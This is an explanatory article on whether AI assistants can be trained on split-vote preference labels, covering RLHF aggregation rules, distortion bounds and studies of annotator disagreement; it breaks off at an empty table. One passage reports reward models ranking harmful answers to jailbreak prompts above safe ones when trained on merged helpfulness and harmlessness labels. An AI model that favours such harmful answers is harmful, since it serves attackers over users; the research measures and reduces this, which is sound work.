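# The fragmentation objection: whether one deployed model can act on distributional preference labels

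## Disagreement in preference labels and the objection it raises

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from human judgments about which of two answers is better. The people making these judgments, called annotators, often disagree, and developers usually train on the majority's choice. Some researchers would rather record the split in the training data, for example that 60% of annotators preferred one answer and 40% the other. According to the fragmentation objection, an assistant still has to respond to each question, and a split vote does not determine how. Keeping the split would therefore either make the training signal unclear or lead to a separate assistant for each group of users.

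### From votes to behaviour

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers prompt a model that can already produce text, collect two responses and ask annotators which one they prefer. Each choice becomes a preference label. Next they train a second network, the reward model, to give responses numerical scores that fit the labels. Finally they train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Engineers call the assistant a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps as well as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

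To connect scores with votes, reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of about 0.4 gives 60%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

The formula treats a 60% figure the same way whether 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or everyone has the same weak preference and picks A six times in ten. RLHF in effect assumes the second case, since, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, it assumes one true reward function, which human choices reflect with some noise.

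Suppose five annotators compare two responses, and three choose A. Developers can store the result in either of these forms:

| Form | Stored record |
|---|---|
| Hard label | A preferred |
| Distributional label | A 0.6, B 0.4 |

A distributional label is also called a soft label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from several annotations per comparison and compares them with majority votes. Developers can also keep the vote shares without new software by entering each comparison once per vote. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and Basile argue for preserving disagreement, an approach they call perspectivism, and describe this kind of duplication as the easiest way to do so.

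Five votes are a small sample, however developers store them. If 60% of a large population prefers A, a random panel of five will produce a majority for B about 32% of the time. It will split three to two for A, matching the population, only about 35% of the time. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds.

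### How often annotators disagree, and why

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets that had previously included only aggregated labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, choosing a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

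*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This covers 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. One dissenter among four is enough, so many of these pairs are not close to an even split. If each response must have at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, the figures fall to 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2.

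The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What the annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Task underspecification | Which reading of a vague prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
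| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Faulty content that some missed or excused | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Declining on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

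Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59 and 0.58), so the percentages are rough. They still show that much of the disagreement is about fairly mundane things, such as length, which plays a part in around 40% of diverging pairs. The choice between complying and refusing plays a part in 5% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, or about 2% of all its pairs. Political opinion is not one of the ten categories.

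The errors row covers pairs in which a response contained an invented fact or some other fault that annotators either missed or weighed differently. No row covers annotators' own slips, such as a misclick or a careless reading. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error, and Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite them for the claim that pure annotation error accounts for less than a quarter of it. The sorting supports only the weaker claim that, for most diverging pairs, a reader can find a sensible reason to prefer either response. It doesn't show whether the annotators voted for that reason.

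There are reasons to doubt that preference labels reliably record what annotators prefer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two feedback datasets and removed the least consistent annotators. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

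Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some annotators have no opinion and answer anyway. Others form one on the spot, and might have formed a different one if the question had been worded differently. Still others have stable preferences but understand the question differently. For example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They accept that votes probably reflect real preferences where one response is plainly better. A 60/40 label may therefore contain less real disagreement than it appears to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems. Hard labels have the same problem, since the majority verdicts themselves flipped.

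### Three prompts with the same split

Even when the disagreement is real, the same split can occur in very different situations. The 60/40 shares in the three cases below are invented, but the first and third prompts and their responses come from MultiPref.

- **The necklace prompt.** A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Response A takes 53 words and leaves it to personal preference. Response B takes 356 words and goes through a list of factors. 60% prefer the short answer and 40% the long one.
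- **The streets prompt.** A user asks whether the city should expand car-free streets, an example from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Response A argues for expansion and response B for keeping current access. 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B.
- **The game prompt.** A user wants ideas for a video game in which the objective is to overthrow the US government. Response A engages with the design question and response B refuses. 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B.

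All three cases get the same distributional label, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The label doesn't show that the first disagreement is about taste, the second about politics and the third about what an assistant should be willing to do.

### What the objection claims

The fragmentation objection has no canonical statement. Its parts appear separately, often in papers that favour keeping disagreement and list the difficulties of doing so. It helps to separate three claims, here called indeterminacy, dilution and splintering, because they rest on different evidence and a critic can hold any one without the others.

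Indeterminacy is the claim that no single behaviour follows from a distribution. Röttger and colleagues come closest to stating it. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written rule. They write that descriptive data "cannot easily be used to train models with one pre-specified behaviour". A social media company enforcing its content policy, for example, needs labels that follow the policy.

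They illustrated the difference by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. The group asked whether they personally found each post hateful agreed little beyond chance (a kappa of 0.20), while the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A control group given only a short definition of hate speech scored 0.15, so the detail in the guidelines made the difference. A developer who wants one behaviour can therefore get consistent labels for it, provided someone first decides on the behaviour and writes it down.

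Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe the same gap in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. Researchers may model a range of opinions, but the system typically still produces one output, and the field has few ways to judge that output except by its resemblance to the majority label. Fleisig and colleagues do not think this is fatal. If one annotator wants an answer free of discrimination and another wants a concise one, a single answer can be both. An answer to the necklace prompt might also satisfy both camps if it is short and its details are well chosen. It is harder to see what would satisfy both camps on the game prompt.

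Conitzer and colleagues raise a related worry, that inconsistent feedback from diverse people will make a system behave inconsistently. They also show that the result can depend on the method of aggregation, the rule that turns many judgments into one. In their example, 23 voters rank three alternatives, and three rules applied to the same rankings each produce a different winner. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, puts B first. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, puts C first.

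This supports the case for indeterminacy, but it is also a problem for anyone who proposes hard labels instead. Majority vote is also a rule that somebody chose, and RLHF adds another when it trains the policy towards the highest score. Developers who use hard labels have already made part of the choice of rule, while distributional labels leave that choice open and visible.

Dilution is the claim that plural labels weaken the training signal. Published criticisms offer less support for it than one might expect. Cabitza and colleagues list three shortcomings of perspectivism, which are the expense of recruiting more annotators, a poor fit with standard machine-learning methods, and harder validation when no single answer counts as correct. Xu and Jurgens mention heavier computation and the difficulty of deciding which annotations to filter out. These are real difficulties, but none of them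 means that a model learns less from a split vote than from a unanimous one.

The belief is easier to find in what developers do. Ghafouri and colleagues say that current practice is to train reward models on majority labels and to filter out or downweight items with high disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left such items out. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make production chat models more engaging, tested the belief by comparing reward models trained only on unanimous pairs with others trained on every conflicting vote. It found that the conflicting votes could still guide training, though it acknowledges that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

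Splintering is the claim that different users end up with different machines. It comes from the literature on personalization, which means adapting answers to an individual user. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) warns of polarization and a loss of social cohesion, partly by analogy with personalized news feeds, and *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalized content can fragment public discourse. Fleisig and colleagues take the more measured view that personalization turns the problem of disagreement into the problem of deciding when personalization is appropriate.

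Splintering depends on a design choice that distributional labels do not require, since a developer can train on split votes and still give every user the same assistant. The splintering claim is also hard to reconcile with the dilution claim, because splintering would produce many decisive assistants and dilution would produce a single vague one. A critic can say that developers must risk one or the other, but that is true only if there is no acceptable behaviour in between.

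### What a model could do with a split vote

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three concrete ways a system can be pluralistic: Overton, distributional and steerable. These appear below alongside other behaviours a developer could choose.

- **Hedging:** give one qualified, middle or non-committal answer.
- **Overton pluralism:** present all the reasonable answers together.
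- **Distributional pluralism:** give each answer as often as a reference population would, so that 60% of replies to the streets prompt argue for expansion.
- **Steerable pluralism:** answer faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified.
- **Personalization:** adapt the answer to what the system has learned or inferred about this user's preferences.
- **Binding action:** make one decision that cannot hold several answers at once, such as refusing the game prompt.

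Sorensen and colleagues caution that a single model may not be able to satisfy all their definitions at once. Wu and Bodhwani add that choosing a behaviour does not settle whose preferences count. The 60% in each of the three prompts is 60% of a particular group of people, and another group might have split the other way.

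## What ordinary training does with a split vote

Developers who merge their annotators' votes face the same 60/40 prompts, and their assistants still end up favouring one answer to each. The main reply to the fragmentation objection starts from the fact that ordinary training also takes sides when annotators disagree, by a rule that the developers may never have stated or noticed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about reward models trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, where the resulting policy "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

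### The hidden voting rule

With only two responses, the majority's choice wins. If the developer enters every vote, a 60/40 split puts A's score about 0.4 ahead. Developers then train the policy to score highly, but penalize it for drifting from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the policy that best balances the two aims:

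$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of giving response $y$, $r(y)$ is its score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gave A and B equally often. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained assistant gives A 60% of the time, matching the vote. Weakening the penalty to $\lambda = 0.1$ raises that to 98%.

With three or more responses, the majority's favourite can lose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to everyone's votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which they define as

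$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

The sum runs over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, and $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$ (one half when $a$ and $b$ are the same response). The Borda count is therefore a response's average share of the vote across all its comparisons.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one. Otherwise, raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO produces the same ordering when responses are ranked by how much more likely each becomes relative to the reference policy.

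*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red wins the Borda count because it takes seven of its ten individual votes against other colours, while blue takes six and green two. The paper presents this result as counterintuitive. It is also defensible, since nobody ranks red last and two of the five people rank blue last.

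Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. If the three blue supporters pretend to like green more than red, blue wins with six votes to green's five and red's four.

A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training gets a different rule. Blue then beats both red and green, so it comes first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. On the same five ballots, switching from these hard labels to distributional labels, with no other change, makes red the winner instead of blue.

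The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give any score to any response, a condition that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) spells out. A real reward model has to score text it has never seen, so it can only approximate the rule. In small simulations, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores agreed closely with Borda counts, and Shirali and colleagues found that DPO also mostly followed the Borda counts.

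### Which responses the annotators see

A Borda count depends on the opposition. Shirali and colleagues make this explicit by averaging over the responses that the developer actually draws for comparison:

$$NBC(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

$NBC$ stands for normalized Borda count, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the developer draws the competing responses. If a response is drawn more often, results against it count for more.

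In their example, half the annotators are of type P and half of type Q, and they value three responses as follows.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type P | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type Q | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response $y_2$ has the highest average. If every annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, a type P annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ 99.3% of the time and a type Q annotator does so 0.2% of the time. Averaging these rates gives $y_1$ 49.8% of the votes against $y_2$. By the same calculation, $y_1$ gets 57.5% against $y_3$, while $y_2$ gets only 52.0% against $y_3$.

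So $y_2$ has a tiny lead over $y_1$ in the direct contest, while $y_1$ does better against $y_3$ than $y_2$ does. Suppose the developer draws $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often and $y_3$ rarely. When $y_3$ makes up 2% of the draws, the Borda counts are 0.5005 for $y_1$ and 0.5014 for $y_2$, and $y_2$ wins. When $y_3$ makes up 4%, the counts are 0.5020 and 0.5018, and $y_1$ wins. The winner changes at about 3.7%. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and $y_3$ is well behind in both. Collecting more votes would not help, because these are the results with unlimited data.

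The two leading responses are almost tied throughout, so the example shows that such a flip is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. To find out, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups valued each answer option, and looked for sampling distributions that would reorder the options. They found such a distribution for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of these the top option changed. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to reorder the options.

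Four in five questions kept the same order, and survey options are a rough stand-in for chatbot responses. But a developer could still unintentionally influence the outcome in a fair number of cases just by changing which responses annotators see.

### What anonymous votes leave out

Training could instead aim for the response that people value most on average. Developers cannot identify that response if they have only anonymous votes, which cannot be linked to particular annotators.

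Two hypothetical populations compare responses A and B. In the uniform population, everyone values A by 0.4 more than B. In the divided population, 80% of people value A by 1.1 more, and the other 20% value B by 6 more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both populations give A about 60% of the votes, even though B's average value is about 0.3 higher in the divided population. A training method that receives only votes gets the same data from both populations, so it has to rank the responses the same way and will be wrong about which response has the higher average value in one of the populations.

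Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for annotators who always pick the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the chance of picking a response changes continuously with its value. Distributional labels don't solve the problem, since both populations produce the same 60/40 label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a hypothetical college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money. Averaging users' gains and losses would favour mentioning the grant. However, the researchers don't assume the average is right, and they warn that catering to whoever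 has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Under some conditions, ordinary training does rank responses by average value. Roughly, individual opinions have to vary independently around each response's average, and in the same way for every response. Everyday inconsistency might meet this condition, but opinions about a response that most people mildly like and a few hate would not.

Developers can do better if they know a little about who gave which label. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two labels from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. A model can use such links to estimate how often one person would repeat a choice, which helps separate real differences between people from random inconsistency in each person's choices.

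If every type of annotator votes on every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly, by a surprising route. For independent Bradley-Terry voters,

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } A)}{P(\text{all prefer } B)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

where $\Delta_u$ is how much more type $u$ values A than B. Unanimous votes therefore reveal the total difference, and with it the average. The catch is that this method throws away every split vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly on the votes can both use the split ones and be sure of reaching the best policy for the average. They suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores instead, which costs more.

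The unanimous-votes method was tested on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. Ordinary reward modelling was already right about nine times in ten in this test, so the theoretical impossibility need not cause large errors in practice.

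Developers can also ask annotators for more than a choice between two responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that ternary preferences are necessary when annotators differ in ways the developer cannot see. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that the outcome depends on what developers ask annotators as well as on how they count the answers.

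### How much average value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value training loses with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the average value of the best possible policy by the average value of the policy that training produces, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means training always finds the best policy. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the value they could have had.

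Each person assigns each response a value between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the response they value more. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the higher-valued one 99.3% of the time, compared with 73% at $\beta = 1$.

A version of their construction with illustrative numbers and $\beta = 5$ shows why some loss is unavoidable. About 9% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 91% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.04. The majority's preference is so slight that they vote against A only slightly more often than they vote for it, while the minority votes for A nearly every time. As a result, A ties with every other response. A's average value is about two and a half times that of any other response, but a developer could not identify it from the votes.

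When each person supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This value is 2.53 at $\beta = 5$ but only 1.08 at $\beta = 1$. Hesitant voters are more informative because how often they pick a response reflects how strongly they feel about it.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It uses no scores and looks for a policy, often a mixture of responses, that no rival policy beats in more than half of head-to-head votes. RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. The table gives approximate values for large $\beta$, with and without a cap on how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

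| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$ |

With a limit on the policy, RLHF and DPO can even have unbounded distortion if the developer picks the two responses in a pair in a correlated way. This happens when annotators mostly compare responses A and B with a third response, C, that the policy is then barely allowed to use. The scores of A and B mainly reflect how each did against C, so training can choose badly between them.

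Later work makes the exponential figure look less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces it to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference policy tends to give. Without a mismatch, RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. With one, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, according to the paper's lay summary. Haghtalab, who helped prove the original result, is also an author of this refinement.

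Distortion also measures the worst case over hypothetical populations. It concerns only the average over everyone, so a policy can do well by this measure and still serve some group of users poorly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups.

### What happens in trained models

The theory concerns idealized training, but Zhang and colleagues studied how real reward models handle diverging preferences. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with merged labels and once with every individual vote, and measured the score gaps on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

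One of these models learned to predict helpfulness scores from merged HelpSteer2 labels. Its average gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a preference and 1.22 where they diverged. Where annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, or 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on every vote also failed to separate split pairs from agreed ones.

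The measure somewhat exaggerates how decisive the models are. It uses only the size of the gap, not its direction, so even random scores would produce a positive number, and pairs that most annotators called ties still had a gap of 0.86. Keeping every vote also made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the response it favoured fell from 79% to 67%. The finding still matters for anyone who expects distributional labels to make a reward model cautious where people disagree, because a model that gives each response a single score has no separate way to represent disagreement.

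Siththaranjan and colleagues found a case where merging affected safety. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. The conflict here is between two instructions, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction the annotator was following, just as it usually doesn't include who the annotator was. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

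A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. Training only on the harmlessness labels reduced this to 3.7%, and training on both sets gave 25.1%, a rate nobody had chosen.

The researchers then trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the bottom of that range, which penalizes contested ones. The rate dropped to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers used the same labels and changed only the training method and the ranking rule.

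In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied how such choices affect the assistants' answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the pairs. They used the ratings to train seven models with DPO and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results.

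The models' scores differed modestly depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

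The format of the ratings and the treatment of disagreement had larger effects on toxicity.

| Choice | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, ratings averaged | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rating per pair | −0.146 |
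| Five-point scale, unanimous pairs only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Keeping all the ratings gives 5,475 training records, about three times as many as keeping one per pair, and requiring unanimity leaves only around 250. The result for averaging is more informative because averaging, like majority voting, produces one rating per pair, yet it did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. Perhaps majority voting mostly loses the strength of people's judgments here. The gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote was more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback.

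### Choosing the rule openly

The reply shows that merging votes is a choice, but not that it is a bad one. A critic of plural labels can accept everything above and ask only that developers announce their rule and stick to it. The reply also leaves the indeterminacy unresolved, since a developer who stores 60/40 labels still needs a rule for acting on them.

The case for majority rule is partly political. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as the default way to settle disagreements. Many people think it gives even the losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when people vote on many questions and those who lose on one can win on another. This only works if the annotators represent the people the assistant will serve, and it offers little to a minority that loses every time.

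Xiao and colleagues show that training on majority labels ranks a response first if it wins a majority against every other response. They add that ordinary training does the same when each pair has only one annotator, which they say is common. But the "majority" on such a pair is one person, so the guarantee covers the votes in the dataset and may not hold for the population. They also find that RLHF fails a test of fairness between subgroups.

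The classic argument for the average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify its approach. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes that society's preferences treat everyone alike and are indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Society must then rank options by the sum of individual utilities, which gives the same order as the average when the population is fixed.

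Shirali and colleagues also favour the average, partly because of a result about which aggregation rules are admissible. But they call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Anyone who chooses the average has to collect more than anonymous votes and decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

A written guideline avoids the need to count votes. Coyne calls this the extension model, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under this model, disagreement means that someone has misread the guideline or that it is unclear, and hard labels are usually fine. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, when they wrote "we are aligning to our preferences". They also screened annotators partly by how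 often the annotators agreed with them. This approach keeps responsibility for the assistant's behaviour with the company, but Coyne says it risks elitism and paternalism because a few designers decide for everyone.

Coyne advises choosing a model for each kind of question. By his criteria, the company could settle the necklace prompt itself, since length is a matter of style and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The streets prompt is politically controversial, so a representative group should have binding input. The choice for the game prompt depends on what developers want to know. If they want to know whether the request breaks company policy, a guideline and hard labels are enough. If they want to know whether the public finds such a game offensive, they need to measure how opinion is divided, and a majority label would erase that division.

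## Whether plural labels weaken the training signal

Whatever rule a developer announces, someone still has to decide how to store the votes. The dilution claim is that a reward model learns less from a 60/40 label than from a hard label. A short calculation shows when this is true.

### How strongly a label pulls

Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the gap between two responses' scores, and let $\sigma(d)$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers A. If a share $p$ of annotators chose A, the usual training penalty, or loss, is

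$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

The slope of $\log\sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$ and the slope of $\log(1-\sigma(d))$ is $-\sigma(d)$, so

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -p\,(1-\sigma(d)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

Training moves the gap in the direction opposite to this slope, and a steeper slope moves it more strongly. In the table, a plus sign means the label widens A's lead, and a minus sign means the label narrows it.

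| Current gap | Predicted share for A | Pull of a hard label for A | Pull of a 60/40 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.41 | 60% | +0.40 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 80% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 95% | +0.05 | −0.35 |

The dilution claim is right about the top row, where the 60/40 label pulls an untrained model only a fifth as hard as the hard label does. But the 60/40 label has a target, a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and it pulls the model back after an overshoot. Beyond a gap of 1.39, this pull back is stronger than the hard label's pull toward a larger gap. The hard label has no finite target, so only other comparisons or the end of training will keep the gap from growing.

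Unanimous comparisons have the same label in both formats, so distributional labels weaken split comparisons relative to unanimous ones. At the start of training, it takes five 60/40 pairs to match one unanimous pair. This weighting is sensible if the aim is to predict how people vote, but not if the aim is for the majority's choice to win by a wide margin. If the only problem is that all the gaps are too small, a developer can weaken the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which has the same effect as enlarging every gap.

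The hard label's pull of 0.5 overstates its average effect. Small panels drawn from a 60/40 population often have a majority for B, and their labels pull the model toward B. With panels of five, the average pull toward A at the start of training is about 0.18. This is higher than the distributional label's 0.10 because the hard labels teach the model that 68% of people prefer A, when 60% do.

### Training on one vote at a time

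Entering each vote as a separate training example doesn't change the average pull. If three votes favor A, two favor B, and the gap is zero, each A example pulls by +0.5 and each B example by −0.5. The average is 0.1, the same as for the distributional label. This holds at any gap, because the average of the separate slopes is again $\sigma(d) - p$.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the equivalence for any number of answer options and shows that the two methods differ only in their variability. For two responses, the pull of a single vote has variance $p(1-p)$, so a 60/40 split gives a standard deviation of 0.49, nearly five times the average pull. The signal in a closely split comparison is faint because the population is divided, not because of the label format.

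Averaging the votes before training removes some of this variability. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that coarse and fine labels give the same expected loss, provided they match the population's share on average. With limited data, finer labels give an equal or lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. The result covers DPO as well as reward models. It does not hold if the annotators are unrepresentative, because their labels then don't match the population's share on average.

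They tested this with simulated labels on a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. An existing reward model supplied the "true" preference share for each pair, and they trained smaller models on either that share or a single vote drawn from it. On unseen pairs from the same source, the two kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy (93.8% and 93.3% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model). On RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, training on the share gave 81.9% and training on the single vote gave 76.7%. Training on three labels (better, same, worse) gave 80.2%, so most of the benefit came from allowing ties.

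A second experiment comes closer to a direct test of dilution. Liu and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 comparisons and replaced more and more of them with ties, which produce no training update when the model scores both responses equally.

| Share of ties | Llama, same source | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
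| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

When 75% of the comparisons were ties, only about 8,000 had a winner, but accuracy barely changed. Accuracy collapsed when every comparison was a tie, because a model can fit every label by giving all responses the same score. So ties can dilute the training signal, but only when almost all of a dataset's labels are evenly split. These ties were simulated, and human ties may be messier.

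### Tests with human votes

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on three classification tasks. In ChaosNLI, 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another. In POPQUORN, about seven people rated the politeness of each text. The third task used photographs from CIFAR-10H with about 50 labels each, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. The last two columns give the KL divergence between the model's predicted shares and the annotators' actual shares, which is zero for a perfect match.

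| Task | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, distributional | Divergence, hard | Divergence, distributional |
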